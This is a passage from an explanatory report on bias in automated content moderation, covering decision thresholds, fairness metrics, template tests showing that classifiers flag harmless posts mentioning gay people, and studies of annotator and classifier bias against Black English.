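The company sets the threshold, but most of the harm from false alarms falls on others. Suppose the company gives a false alarm a weight of 1 and a miss a weight of 19, which puts the threshold at 1/(1 + 19), or 0.05. Suppose each false alarm also does 9 units of harm to users, such as lost customers or health advice that nobody sees, and the company leaves this out. Including it would raise the threshold to 10/(10 + 19), or about 0.34.

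Victims, however, also suffer harm that the company ignores. If a miss is weighted at 190 to include that harm, the threshold falls back to 0.05. The objection therefore needs evidence that companies undercount harm to wrongly flagged users by more than they undercount harm to victims. This seems likely for material that nobody could mistake for abuse. The law has also begun to penalize platforms for some misses, and the Take It Down Act has no comparable penalty for wrong removals.

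A second objection is that the high harm assigned to missing abuse material is right for that material but not for sex education. Elkan allows the harm of an error to vary from case to case, as the loss from a fraud varies with the size of the payment. Suppose a missed abuse image does 1,000 units of harm, and missed adult nudity does 1, the same as a false alarm. A picture has a 5% chance of being banned adult nudity and a 0.01% chance of being an abuse image. The expected harm of leaving it up is 0.05 × 1 + 0.0001 × 1,000 = 0.15, and the expected harm of removing it is about 0.95, so it should stay. A platform with a single "sexual" score and a threshold of 0.05 would remove it.

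One objection to using separate scores is that they are unreliable, particularly when a classifier has to judge whether someone is 17 or 19. That is a fair reason for caution with sexual pictures of people who look young, but not for flagging a diagram of a cervix.

Human review changes the calculation more than any other measure. Suppose a miss is still 19 times as bad as a false alarm, a review is a fifth as bad as a false alarm, and reviewers are always right. Review is then better than leaving a post up once *p* exceeds about 0.01, and better than automatic removal until *p* reaches 0.8, so the threshold for automatic removal rises from 0.05 to 0.8. This supports the advice of the LGBTQ media organisation GLAAD. Futurism's *Suspicious Compliance* quotes GLAAD as saying that AI should flag posts for human review rather than remove them automatically. EFF also wants automation to assist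 moderators, and cites the Santa Clara Principles, a set of civil society standards under which companies should automate only with "sufficiently high confidence" in accuracy.

Reviewers would have too many posts to check. In the two-group example, they would have to look at 71% of A's harmless posts and 94% of B's, which no platform could afford. Review works well when the classifier already separates most harmless posts from violations. Reviewers also make mistakes, as one did with the top surgery fundraiser.

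An age limit or warning label does less damage to a harmless post than removal does, so the formula gives these milder actions a lower probability threshold. If the harm of a wrong label is set at 0.2 and a correct label prevents all the harm of a miss, the threshold falls to about 0.01. The platform will then label many more harmless posts than it would have removed. That may be a worthwhile trade-off for a nude painting, but less so for a gay teenager's coming-out video if the label hides it from other teenagers. When an intimate image is shared without consent, a label hardly helps the victim.

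### Separate thresholds and incompatible measures

A platform could give each group its own threshold. In the example, raising group B's threshold from 0.05 to 0.125 would lower its false positive rate to 15%, the same as group A's.

If the classifier's scores for group B's posts are one unit of log-odds too high, the new threshold just corrects that error. But if the scores are true probabilities, using the new threshold means treating a missed violation as 7 times as bad as a false alarm in group B and 19 times as bad in group A. Queer people whose former partners post their intimate images might reasonably object, because those images would be more likely to stay up.

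Setting different thresholds for different groups would also create practical problems. The platform would have to know or guess who is gay or transgender, and British and European data protection law gives special protection to information about sexual orientation. The different thresholds could bring discrimination claims, and if the platform relied on hashtags, anyone could add one to get the more lenient treatment. Thresholds based on a post's subject or setting, such as a breast cancer forum, avoid most of these difficulties.

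Even with unlimited freedom to set thresholds, a platform can't generally make every measure of fairness equal. Take two groups with 10,000 posts each, of which 200 are violations in one and 1,000 in the other. Suppose the classifier has a recall of 80% and a precision of 50% in both. In the first group it catches 160 violations and makes 160 false alarms among 9,800 harmless posts, a false positive rate of 1.6%. In the second it catches 800 and makes 800 false alarms among 9,000, a rate of 8.9%. With *b* as the share of posts that are violations, often called the base rate, the general relation is

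false positive rate = *b*/(1 − *b*) × recall × (1 − precision)/precision.

When recall and precision are the same in both groups but *b* differs, the false positive rates must differ too, unless the classifier makes no false alarms or catches nothing. Equalising the false positive rates makes precision or recall differ instead. For example, if scores are true probabilities and the thresholds are 0.05 for A and 0.125 for B, both groups have a false positive rate of 15% and a recall of 48%, but precision is 9% in A and 21% in B.

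A company can therefore defend a filter that looks biased by choosing the measure on which it does well. For example, it could truthfully say that flags from the classifier with 50% precision are equally reliable for every group, even though harmless posts from one group were over five times as likely to be flagged. The false positive rate matters most for over-flagging because it measures how likely a harmless post is to be flagged.

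The base rates come from annotators' labels, which may be wrong. If 800 of the second group's 1,000 labeled violations were harmless uses of reclaimed slurs, each group would have 200 violations, and it would be mathematically possible for the platform to treat them equally on all three measures.

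## Controlled tests that change one identity word in a sentence

When a classifier flags harmless posts about gay people more often than other harmless posts, the cause may be the word "gay" or some other difference between the posts, such as more swearing. A template test separates these explanations. A researcher writes a sentence with a gap, such as "I am a ___ person, ask me anything", fills the gap with different identity terms and compares the scores. The rest of the sentence stays the same, so if "gay" scores 0.7 and "tall" scores 0.1, the word accounts for the whole difference. Unreliable base rates don't affect the comparison, because the researcher makes each sentence plainly harmless or plainly abusive and uses the same sentences for every group.

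*Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of classifiers that rated "Some people are gay" as toxic and "Some people are straight" as nontoxic. Such a comparison is fair only if swapping the two words doesn't change whether the sentence is abusive. A stereotype about gay people may make no sense when applied to straight people, so researchers mostly use short, plain sentences.

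Most of these tests vary the group that a sentence mentions. In *Who Speaks Matters*, Malik, Sharma and colleagues (2025) instead added markers of the speaker's ethnicity and found that these could also change a language model's verdict, though larger models were less affected.

### Perspective in 2017

Jigsaw launched Perspective in 2017, and newspapers including the New York Times and the Guardian used it to manage reader comments. That year, Wired used Perspective's scores to publish a map of America's most toxic commenters that ranked Vermont first. Jessamyn West, a Vermont librarian, tried the tool and found that it treated statements that someone was Black or gay as toxic.

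According to Engadget's *Google’s comment-ranking system will be a hit with the alt-right* (2017), "I am a gay black woman" scored 87% for toxicity and "I am a black trans woman with HIV" scored 77%, while "I am a man" was among the phrases rated least toxic. MIT Technology Review found errors in both directions, with "Few Muslims are a terrorist threat" scoring 79% and "race war now" only 24%.

Journalists and users came up with these sentences themselves, and the best-known pair is not a proper template test. "I am a man" and "I am a gay black woman" differ in gender, race and sexual orientation, so the scores can't show which word raised the second one. Still, a score of 87% for the second sentence is an obvious error even without a comparison.

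Jigsaw told Engadget that Perspective was a work in progress and that it expected false positives. In *Google’s Jigsaw Expands Troll-Fighting Tool Amid Concerns of Racial Bias*, Roberts (2017) reported an anonymous source's explanation, now the usual one, that such phrases often appeared in offensive comments. In *Fairness matters*, published by Google, Hutchinson (2018) also blamed the training data.

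### Repairing a classifier trained on Wikipedia comments

In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017), Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw tested that explanation on a classifier they could retrain. They used 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Human raters had labelled each comment as toxic or not. The researchers counted how often identity terms appeared in toxic comments and in all comments.

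| Term | Share of toxic comments | Share of all comments | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 6 |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 5 |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 4 |
| lesbian | 0.10% | 0.04% | 2.5 |
| transgender | 0.04% | 0.02% | 2 |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 2 |
| white | 0.90% | 0.70% | 1.3 |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 1.2 |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 0.7 |

In a test set from the same source, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training comments had the same rate, about 58% of those containing "gay" were toxic (6 × 9.6%). With so few harmless examples, the model could reduce its training error by treating the word as a sign of toxicity. The imbalance was small for "black" and slightly larger for "white", so it can't explain every bad score that users found in Perspective.

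For the template test, Dixon and colleagues generated 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. "I am a ___ person, ask me anything" was one of the harmless templates, and "I hate all ___" was one of the toxic ones. They then compared each term's false positive rate, FPR_t, with the rate for the whole set, and added up the differences:

Σ |FPR − FPR_t|.

The sum is zero if harmless sentences are equally likely to be flagged whichever term they contain. The researchers also calculated the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen toxic item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1 means every toxic item scores higher than every harmless one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

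To correct this, the researchers added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the affected terms. They assumed these were harmless, and a check of 1,000 found that 99.5% were. Toxic comments tend to be short, so the researchers added enough passages of each length to bring the toxic share of text containing each term down to the average for comments of that length. As a control, they trained another model with 4,620 randomly chosen passages to test whether extra data of any kind would help. They trained each version ten times.

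| | Original | Random passages | Targeted passages |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AUC, ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |
| AUC, template sentences | 0.952 | 0.946 | 0.960 |
| Sum of false positive differences | 74.13 | 77.72 | 52.94 |
| Sum of false negative differences | 36.73 | 36.91 | 30.73 |

The targeted passages, which corrected the imbalance, cut the false positive differences by 29%, while the random ones slightly increased them. This is good evidence that the imbalance caused much of the error, but most of the difference between terms remained. The sums are too large for about fifty terms in a single run, so they presumably combine all ten runs. If so, a typical term's false positive rate was about 15 percentage points from the overall rate before the repair and about 10 points from it afterward.

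The AUC on ordinary comments hardly changed, probably because so few comments contained terms like "gay". According to the table of terms, only about 640 training comments contained that word, and by the estimate above, about 270 of those were harmless. Flagging all 270 would raise a model's overall false positive rate by only about 0.2 percentage points.

### Comparing scores within and between groups

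The sum of differences depends on the threshold, and customers of a service like Perspective choose their own. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, therefore proposed three versions of the AUC, which need no threshold. Suppose a classifier gives eight comments these scores:

| | Harmless | Toxic |
|---|---|---|
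| Comments that mention gay people | 0.60, 0.70 | 0.80, 0.90 |
| Other comments | 0.10, 0.20 | 0.50, 0.65 |

The subgroup AUC uses only comments that mention the group. Here it is a perfect 1, because both toxic comments about gay people score above both harmless ones.

A second measure, which Borkan and colleagues call "background positive, subgroup negative" (BPSN), compares harmless comments about the group with toxic comments about other subjects. In only one of the four pairs does the toxic comment score higher, at 0.65 against 0.60, so the BPSN AUC is 0.25. To catch both toxic comments about other subjects, a platform needs a threshold below 0.50, which also flags every harmless comment about gay people. The remaining measure, BNSP, compares toxic comments about the group with harmless comments about other subjects. Its AUC is 1 here, and a low value would mean that the classifier tends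 to miss abuse of the group.

Borkan and colleagues used these measures to compare Perspective's first version with a later one that Jigsaw retrained using the method from the Wikipedia experiment. On template sentences, the first version's BPSN AUC was 0.43 for "homosexual", 0.57 for "gay" and 0.67 for "lesbian". The 0.43 means that a harmless sentence containing "homosexual" was more likely than not to score above a toxic sentence about another group. The subgroup AUC for these words was at least 0.98, so a test that used only sentences about gay people would have shown almost no problem.

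In the later version, the BPSN AUC rose to 0.91 for "homosexual", 0.84 for "gay" and 0.98 for "lesbian", which means retraining had moved most harmless sentences containing these words below the toxic ones. But another of the paper's measures implies that a harmless sentence containing "gay" still scored higher than a harmless sentence about another group 97% of the time.

### Harmless sentences that resemble hateful ones

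A classifier can pass a test of harmless sentences by flagging nothing. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) therefore includes 18 tests of hateful sentences and 11 of harmless ones, with 3,728 sentences in all. The researchers chose the tests after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 employees of organisations that work on online hate. Each harmless sentence slightly alters a hateful one, so "I hate immigrants" becomes "I love immigrants". Five annotators checked every sentence, and the researchers dropped any sentence if more than one annotator disagreed with its intended label.

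In a December 2020 test that used its identity-attack score and a threshold of 0.5, Perspective wrongly flagged 16% of neutral statements such as "I live with two ___" and 46% of positive ones such as "I love ___". It did far worse when a harmless sentence contained hateful wording, flagging 96% of sentences like "No ___ deserves to die" and 84% of those that quoted hate in order to condemn it. It also flagged most reclaimed slurs. SiftNinja, a commercial rival, flagged none of the neutral or positive statements, but it caught only 9% of the hateful sentences.

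Perspective's accuracy was about 80% for each of the seven groups in HateCheck: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. This figure combines hateful and harmless sentences, so two groups could have the same accuracy but different false positive rates. The seven groups also don't include men or straight people for comparison, so equal results can't rule out a bias against all seven.

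Röttger and colleagues warn that a good result shows only that a filter lacks one particular weakness. The result also applies to only one language. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the approach to ten languages, but leaves out reclaimed slurs because most of those languages have no direct equivalents.

### Five commercial services in 2024

In *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent about five million queries to five moderation APIs between March and August 2024. They first measured error rates on existing datasets, half hateful and half harmless. The table gives results for Civil Comments, where the abuse is mostly explicit, and for the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC), which focuses on stereotypes and implied hate.

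| Service | Civil Comments: harmless flagged | Civil Comments: hateful missed | SBIC: harmless flagged | SBIC: hateful missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| Microsoft Azure | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55.0% |

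All five missed a larger share of hate in SBIC. The worst error rates were higher on ToxiGen, a dataset of mostly machine-written sentences without obvious abuse. Perspective missed 75% of the hateful sentences there, and Google flagged 385 of 400 sentences about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless.

In the controlled test, Hartmann and colleagues replaced terms for marginalised groups with terms for the corresponding majority. They made 25,738 sentence pairs from the 2017 templates and 9,190 from HateXplain, a dataset of sentences written by people. All five services scored LGBTQ terms higher than their majority counterparts in both sets. Terms for gay people raised the score by an average of 0.24, while the broader label "LGBTQ+" raised it by 0.05. The differences were small for terms relating to women and Black people, and Latino terms often scored lower than "white".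 OpenAI's service showed the least bias overall and Amazon's showed the most, mainly against Muslims and Jews, although Amazon's had some of the lowest error rates in the first experiment.

The researchers also hid individual words in misclassified sentences to see which ones affected the score. Identity terms were among the words that contributed most to false positives. Reliance on these terms also helps explain why the services missed some hate speech. A sentence that ties people's worth to the melanin in their skin is racist but doesn't name a race, so a classifier that relies on group names has little to detect. Hartmann and colleagues found that the services under-moderated implied hate especially when its targets were LGBTQ or disabled people. A filter can therefore remove a gay user's harmless post and leave up a veiled attack on that user.

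The training imbalance may persist. In HateXplain, a dataset made for studying hate speech, 85% of the sentences containing neutral terms for marginalised groups were labelled as hate speech. The figure is a poor guide to ordinary conversation, but a classifier trained on such a dataset would have few examples of harmless uses of these words.

### Disagreement between seven systems

Fasching and Lelkes (2025) used templates on a much larger scale in *Model-Dependent Moderation*. They combined names for 125 groups, some of them slurs, with stock phrases to generate about 1.3 million sentences, of which 958,500 were hateful, 318,750 positive and 60,000 neutral. The groups included gay people, Muslims, graduate students and Nazis. They tested Perspective, dedicated moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral, and four general language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek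 V3.

On the hateful sentences, average scores ran from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service. These scores aren't on a common scale, so the gap is weaker evidence of disagreement than it looks. The score at which each of the four language models classified a sentence as hate speech also depended on which group the sentence was about.

The results for positive sentences without slurs are more encouraging than those of the earlier tests. Five of the systems gave these sentences an average score below 0.02. Perspective and Mistral's service averaged around 0.1, partly because they gave higher scores to sentences about groups such as white nationalists. These averages aren't the share of sentences flagged, although Fasching and Lelkes call them false positive rates. An average of 0.1 could mean that every sentence scored 0.1 and none was flagged, or that one in ten scored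 1 and the rest scored 0.

The systems disagreed most about positive sentences that contained slurs, such as "All [slur] are great people." For anti-Black slurs, average scores ranged from 0.855 to 0.998 for Claude and from 0.018 to 0.142 for OpenAI's moderation service. A platform could therefore remove or keep the same sentence depending on which system it used.

It isn't obvious which system was right. Fasching and Lelkes treat these sentences as implied hate, which is reasonable if someone outside the group wrote them. But a member of the group could be reclaiming the slur, and readers can't tell from the sentence alone who wrote it. The researchers had no human judgments to check the systems against, though the Annenberg School for Communication, where they work, says they are now comparing the results with people's perceptions of hate speech.

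Rewording the instructions made little difference. In a trial with 1,000 sentences and ten prompts, each language model's results were highly consistent across prompts, but different models gave different results from one another. These models date from 2024 and newer ones have replaced them, so the individual scores are out of date. The inconsistency between models may remain, since *xList-Hate* (2026) still describes their differing standards as an unresolved problem.

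### Do artificial sentences exaggerate the problem?

AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google* reports that Perspective gave "As a Black woman, I agree with the previous comment" a score of 32%, which fell to 3% when "a Black woman" was replaced with "a French man". A site with a threshold of 50% would publish both comments, while one with a threshold of 30% would flag only the Black woman's. A template test like this can't show how often people write such sentences or what happens to them afterwards.

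Dixon and colleagues point out that comments containing "gay" may even appear sooner than others if a site reviews every comment before publication and starts with the highest scores.

Critics of template tests can also argue that the sentences lack the context of real posts. "I am gay" gives a classifier almost no information beyond the identity term, whereas a real post usually contains other words that suggest a harmless meaning. Some evidence supports this. Borkan and colleagues found more bias in comments under 100 characters than in comments of all lengths. Hartmann and colleagues examined a sample of false positives by hand and found that neutral sentences flagged for an identity term made up 27% of Microsoft's errors but only 6% of Perspective's.

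The most direct way to check template results is to compare them with results on real comments. Borkan and colleagues did this with 1.8 million comments from online forums, including 450,000 that raters had labelled for the identities they mentioned. Perspective showed more bias on the real comments than on the templates, but the groups with the worst results were broadly the same in both. For short comments that mentioned homosexuality, the first version of Perspective gave harmless and toxic comments scores that overlapped almost entirely.

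Part of that gap probably exists because real comments can be sarcastic or ambiguous, which makes them harder to classify, and the raters may have shared some of the classifier's biases. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that templates generally exaggerate the problem. Templates may even understate it once a developer has trained a model to handle the words they test. After Jigsaw retrained Perspective, its results improved greatly on the templates and noticeably on short real comments, but barely changed on real comments of all lengths.

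## Experiments on annotators and the labelling of Black English

Template tests suit identity terms because a researcher can swap one word and leave the rest of the sentence unchanged. Dialect is harder to test this way because it affects a sentence's grammar, spelling and vocabulary. Much of the research on Black English instead examines how people label the examples used to train a classifier.

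Suppose annotators label 1,000 harmless posts in standard English and 1,000 in Black English, and wrongly mark 50 of the standard English posts and 150 of the Black English ones as offensive. A classifier that reproduced those labels perfectly would have false positive rates of 5% and 15%. Its developer would see no errors, because the test labels come from the same annotators.

A disparity can arise even earlier, when researchers choose which posts to label. Abuse is rare, so they often search for posts that contain words from a list of insults. Some of those words are common in Black English, so the search returns many Black English posts that contain them but few that don't.

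### Estimating dialect from a tweet

Twitter doesn't record its users' dialect, so most of these studies estimate it with a statistical model that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor introduced in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016). They matched 59.2 million tweets from 2013 to the census areas where people had sent them, which typically have 600 to 3,000 residents. The model learned which words were typical of areas with many Black, white, Hispanic or Asian residents, and it estimates how much of a tweet's language belongs to each group's vocabulary. Researchers commonly count a tweet as Black English if the Black share is at least 80%, although *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework* (2021) reports similar patterns with a cut-off of 60%.

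The model does detect real features of the dialect. The habitual "be" was about 12 times as common in tweets by users it classed as Black-aligned as in tweets by users it classed as white-aligned. But many Black Americans don't tweet in Black English, and some people who aren't Black do. *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* (2017) points out that a tweet can also get a high score because of its author's neighbourhood rather than its words. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested a classifier on Black English tweets, one of which consisted entirely of "Smh" ("shaking my head").

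More seriously, the words the model associates with Black neighbourhoods include "bxtch" and "axx". A tweet can therefore count as Black English partly because it contains a respelled swear word. If a toxicity classifier then flags the tweet for the swearing, it will look biased against the dialect.

### From labels to classifiers

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) applied this estimate to two Twitter datasets that researchers often used to train hate speech detectors. Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, had labelled about 25,000 tweets in one dataset as hate speech, offensive or neither, and about 100,000 in the other as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these.

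The Black English score had a correlation of 0.42 with the "offensive" label and about 0.35 with "abusive", where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlations with the hate labels were much weaker, at 0.14 in the larger dataset and slightly below zero in the smaller. Removing all tweets that contained a given word made little difference, except that the correlation with "hateful" fell from 0.14 to 0.05 without tweets containing the n-word spelled with "-a" at the end.

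The researchers then trained a classifier on each dataset.

| Training data | Measure | Black English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 25,000 tweets | Wrongly marked "offensive" | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| 25,000 tweets | Accuracy | 94.3% | 87.5% |
| 100,000 tweets | Wrongly marked "abusive" | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| 100,000 tweets | Accuracy | 81.4% | 82.7% |

The classifier trained on the smaller dataset was more accurate on Black English, even though its false positive rate there was five times as high. This is possible only if annotators had labelled at least 87% of the Black English test tweets offensive, so that a classifier could flag nearly all of them and still be right most of the time. An auditor who compared only accuracy would have concluded that the classifier favoured Black English.

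The annotators had not marked these false-positive tweets as offensive or abusive, so the classifiers were adding errors of their own. According to *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020), a model could learn to associate the dialect with abuse even from perfect labels. This is one reason some researchers try to correct the model as well as the data.

Sap and colleagues also ran the classifiers on tweets from survey participants who had stated their race, 374 of them Black and 3,184 white. On average, the classifier trained on the smaller dataset gave Black users' tweets a 20.0% probability of being offensive, and white users' tweets 13.5%. This comparison avoids the weaknesses of the dialect estimate, but it doesn't control for what people were tweeting about.

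### Telling annotators about the author

To test the labelling itself, Sap and colleagues had crowdworkers rate 1,351 tweets under three conditions, with five ratings per tweet in each condition. One group saw only the text, a second also saw the tweet's estimated dialect, and a third saw the text with the author's likely race, inferred from the dialect. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for the tweets in Black English.

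| What annotators saw | Offensive to you? | Offensive to anyone? |
|---|---:|---:|
| Text only | 26.9% | 42.5% |
| Text and likely dialect | 23.2% | 33.1% |
| Text and author's likely race | 18.0% | 30.1% |

All the differences from the text-only group were statistically significant except the fall from 26.9% to 23.2%. All three groups rated the same tweets, so the labels depended partly on what the annotators knew about the author.

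However, besides a fact about the author, the annotators received instructions stating that Black speakers use the n-word with "-a" and the suffix "-ass" harmlessly. In the race condition, the instructions also included worked examples, such as "I got my black ass handed to me during this basketball game", with the answer "not toxic". The researchers acknowledge that some annotators may have followed the hint or wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. The sample also included tweets that earlier annotators had labelled hateful or abusive, so part of the drop could come from annotators excusing real abuse. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) warns that cues like these can also backfire by bringing out annotators' own biases.

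### A check on five datasets

In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained a simple classifier on each of five Twitter datasets. They then ran all five on tweets by people who mostly wrote in Black-aligned or white-aligned English. The table shows one label from each classifier.

| Who labelled the training data | Label | Black-aligned tweets flagged | White-aligned tweets flagged |
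|---|---|---:|---:|
| Researchers, with an outside reviewer | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% |
| Feminist and anti-racism activists | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| Crowdworkers in the US | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% |
| Researchers | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| Crowdworkers, 48% of them in Venezuela | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% |

The activists' labels led to about as large a ratio as the crowdworkers' did, so expert knowledge about racism and sexism evidently didn't prevent the problem. The classifier in the last row also marked 2.8% of Black-aligned tweets as spam, against 1.5% of white-aligned ones. Offensiveness doesn't easily explain that difference, which may arise because the classifier flags unfamiliar language.

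The study is only partly independent of the one by Sap and colleagues, because it uses the same dialect estimate and three of its five datasets also appear in their paper. But it adds a useful control by comparing tweets that contain the same keyword. The n-word with "-a" appeared in about 2.25% of Black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned ones. Among tweets containing it, most of the gaps shrank and a few reversed. For example, the classifier trained on the American crowdworkers' labels marked 57.8% of the Black-aligned tweets as hate speech, compared with 64.5% of the white-aligned ones.

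That classifier labelled over 99% of tweets containing the n-word as either hate speech or offensive, in both the Black-aligned and white-aligned groups. Flagging the word therefore hurts Black users mainly because they use it more. The classifier flagged about 22% of all Black-aligned tweets and 8% of white-aligned ones, but the n-word can account for only about 2 points of that 14-point gap. "Bitch", the other keyword that Davidson and colleagues examined, can account for about 1 more. Other swear words presumably add to that, but the study didn't test them.

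### Who does the labelling

Annotators' beliefs might also affect their labels. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 Americans rate 15 posts, then asked about their politics and attitudes. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to find anti-Black posts less offensive (a correlation of −0.51). They were also slightly more likely to rate posts in Black English as racist (a correlation of 0.09). None of the attitudes predicted how offensive people found the Black English posts, and Black and white participants didn't differ significantly in those ratings.

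A larger set of 571 posts, some with swearing, produced somewhat clearer results. Conservatives and people with traditional values rated the Black English posts as more offensive, though the effects were still modest. Prejudice therefore seems to be a better explanation for annotators missing racism than for their over-flagging Black English. Familiarity with the dialect may matter more, but it wasn't among the seven attitudes in the study.

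Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, compared African American raters, LGBTQ raters and a control group of people who were neither. Five people from each group rated each of 25,500 comments from news sites. On average, the African American and control groups were about equally likely to call a comment toxic, and the LGBTQ group was only slightly more likely.

The averages hide disagreements in which sometimes one group gave the higher rating and sometimes the other. On 12.4% of comments, the mean ratings of the African American and control groups differed by at least one point on a four-point scale. With five raters from each group, chance alone would produce some gaps of that size. But 71% of the comments with such gaps mentioned an identity group, compared with about half of those on which the two groups agreed exactly.

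One commenter complained that people can say anything about Mexicans, Hispanics and Black people, but "the Republican Party draws the line on white women". All five control raters called the comment toxic, and none of the African American raters did. Four of the five control raters also called "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" toxic, while no LGBTQ rater did. Both examples come from the comments with the largest disagreements. They also concern what people say about a group, so they are only indirect evidence about dialect.

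The differences between the groups' ratings carried over into the models trained on them. On HateCheck, the set of hateful and harmless sentences described earlier, the model trained on the LGBTQ group's ratings had an AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.75 for the control group's and 0.71 for the African American group's. The model trained on African American ratings was also worse than the control model at telling harmless sentences containing "gay" or "queer" from abuse of other groups.

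### What majority voting does

Many datasets reduce several annotators' votes to a single majority label. If four control raters and one African American rater had judged the comment about the Republican Party, it would have been labelled toxic by four votes to one, and the training data would not have included the African American rater's judgment.

Suppose all Americans would split as those ten raters did, with African Americans finding the comment harmless and everyone else finding it toxic. African Americans make up 13.4% of the population, according to the figure Goyal and colleagues use, so a random panel of five would include three or more of them only about 2% of the time. Majority voting would therefore label comments like this one toxic about 98% of the time. A model trained on those majority labels would learn a toxicity score of about 0.98 for such comments, compared with about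 0.87 if it were trained on the individual votes.

Majority voting removes occasional mistakes when most annotators read a post correctly, but it makes the labels worse when most of them misread it. Keeping the individual votes preserves the disagreement, but a score of 0.87 would still be above most thresholds.

Changing who is on the panel can have a larger effect, especially if the other annotators are unsure. If five annotators each independently have a 60% chance of marking a harmless Black English post offensive, the majority will mark it offensive 68% of the time. Replacing one of them with a speaker of the dialect who recognises the post as harmless lowers that to 48%.

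### Tests since 2019

Ghimire tested toxic-bert, a free toxicity classifier trained on data from Jigsaw, on 10,000 tweets in Black English and 10,000 in standard English. The average toxicity score was 0.279 for Black English and 0.148 for standard English, a ratio Ghimire reports as 1.8. For "identity hate" the averages were 0.046 and 0.005, a ratio of 8.8. That ratio is so large mainly because the standard English score is close to zero. An average of 0.046 is far below any usual threshold, although a few tweets could still have scored high.

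The benchmark is recent, but it uses tweets from 2013 and an older model, toxic-bert, whose documentation recommends the Detoxify library as its successor. Ghimire didn't match the tweets for meaning or control for swearing, and calculated false positive rates by assuming that all 20,000 tweets were harmless. The results are good evidence that the model scores the two sets of tweets differently, but weak evidence that dialect causes the difference.

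*A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, Nery and colleagues, 2024) came closer to isolating dialect. Perspective gave "I can't forget you" a toxicity score of 0.04 and "Cant fuhgit you" a score of 0.24. Detoxify's scores rose from 0.03 to 0.76, and those of its "unbiased" version from 0.02 to 0.53. Neither sentence contains a swear word or names a group, so only the spelling can have raised the scores.

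Resende and colleagues also found that toxicity scores tended to rise with the number of Black English expressions in a text, even when they controlled for grammar and types of word. Removing swear words made no significant difference. However, their list of expressions is a crude measure, because about one per sentence appeared in interviews with Black speakers and just as many in interviews with white speakers from Ohio.

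There is less evidence about the large language models that platforms now use as moderators. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) compares models' replies to matched inputs in Black English and standard English, which is a different task from judging whether a post breaks a rule. It also scores the replies with Detoxify, which might give a reply a higher toxicity score just for imitating the user's dialect. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested five moderation systems, including two current models built for moderation, in eleven languages, but for Black English it relies on the studies of annotators and older classifiers described above.

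### Biased labels or different tweets?

Sap and colleagues assumed that the average tweet is equally toxic in every dialect. Without that assumption, a higher flagging rate could partly reflect more swearing, more hostility or different subjects. Davidson and colleagues say they can't rule this out. Davidson and Bhattacharya (2020), in *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling*, found that some topics in the 100,000-tweet dataset were strongly associated with Black English and unusually likely to be labelled abusive.

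The best evidence for biased labels is still the experiment with dialect and race cues, because it held the tweets constant. The race cue cut the share of "offensive to anyone" answers by more than a quarter, which is a large effect even if some of it came from hints in the instructions. But the experiment can't show how much of the gap between trained classifiers comes from the labels and how much from the choice of tweets or the models.

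Whether a filter is wrong to flag harmless swearing depends on the platform's policy. In Black English, "I saw his ass yesterday" can simply mean "I saw him yesterday". Sap and colleagues report that Perspective scored the first sentence 95% for toxicity and the second 6%. Flagging the first sentence is a plain error if the platform bans only abuse. If it bans all profanity, the flag may be correct, and the complaint is that the policy treats an ordinary way of referring to someone as obscene.

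An experiment with matched rewrites could separate these possibilities. Speakers of Black English would rewrite real posts in two ways, once changing only the grammar and spelling and once also replacing any swearing. Separate groups of annotators would then label the originals and the rewrites without knowing about the other versions. If "she at the library studying" was labelled offensive more often than "she is at the library studying", neither topic nor profanity could be the cause. Ghimire's demonstration tool includes this pair, but the ratios of 1.8 and 8.8 come from unmatched tweets.

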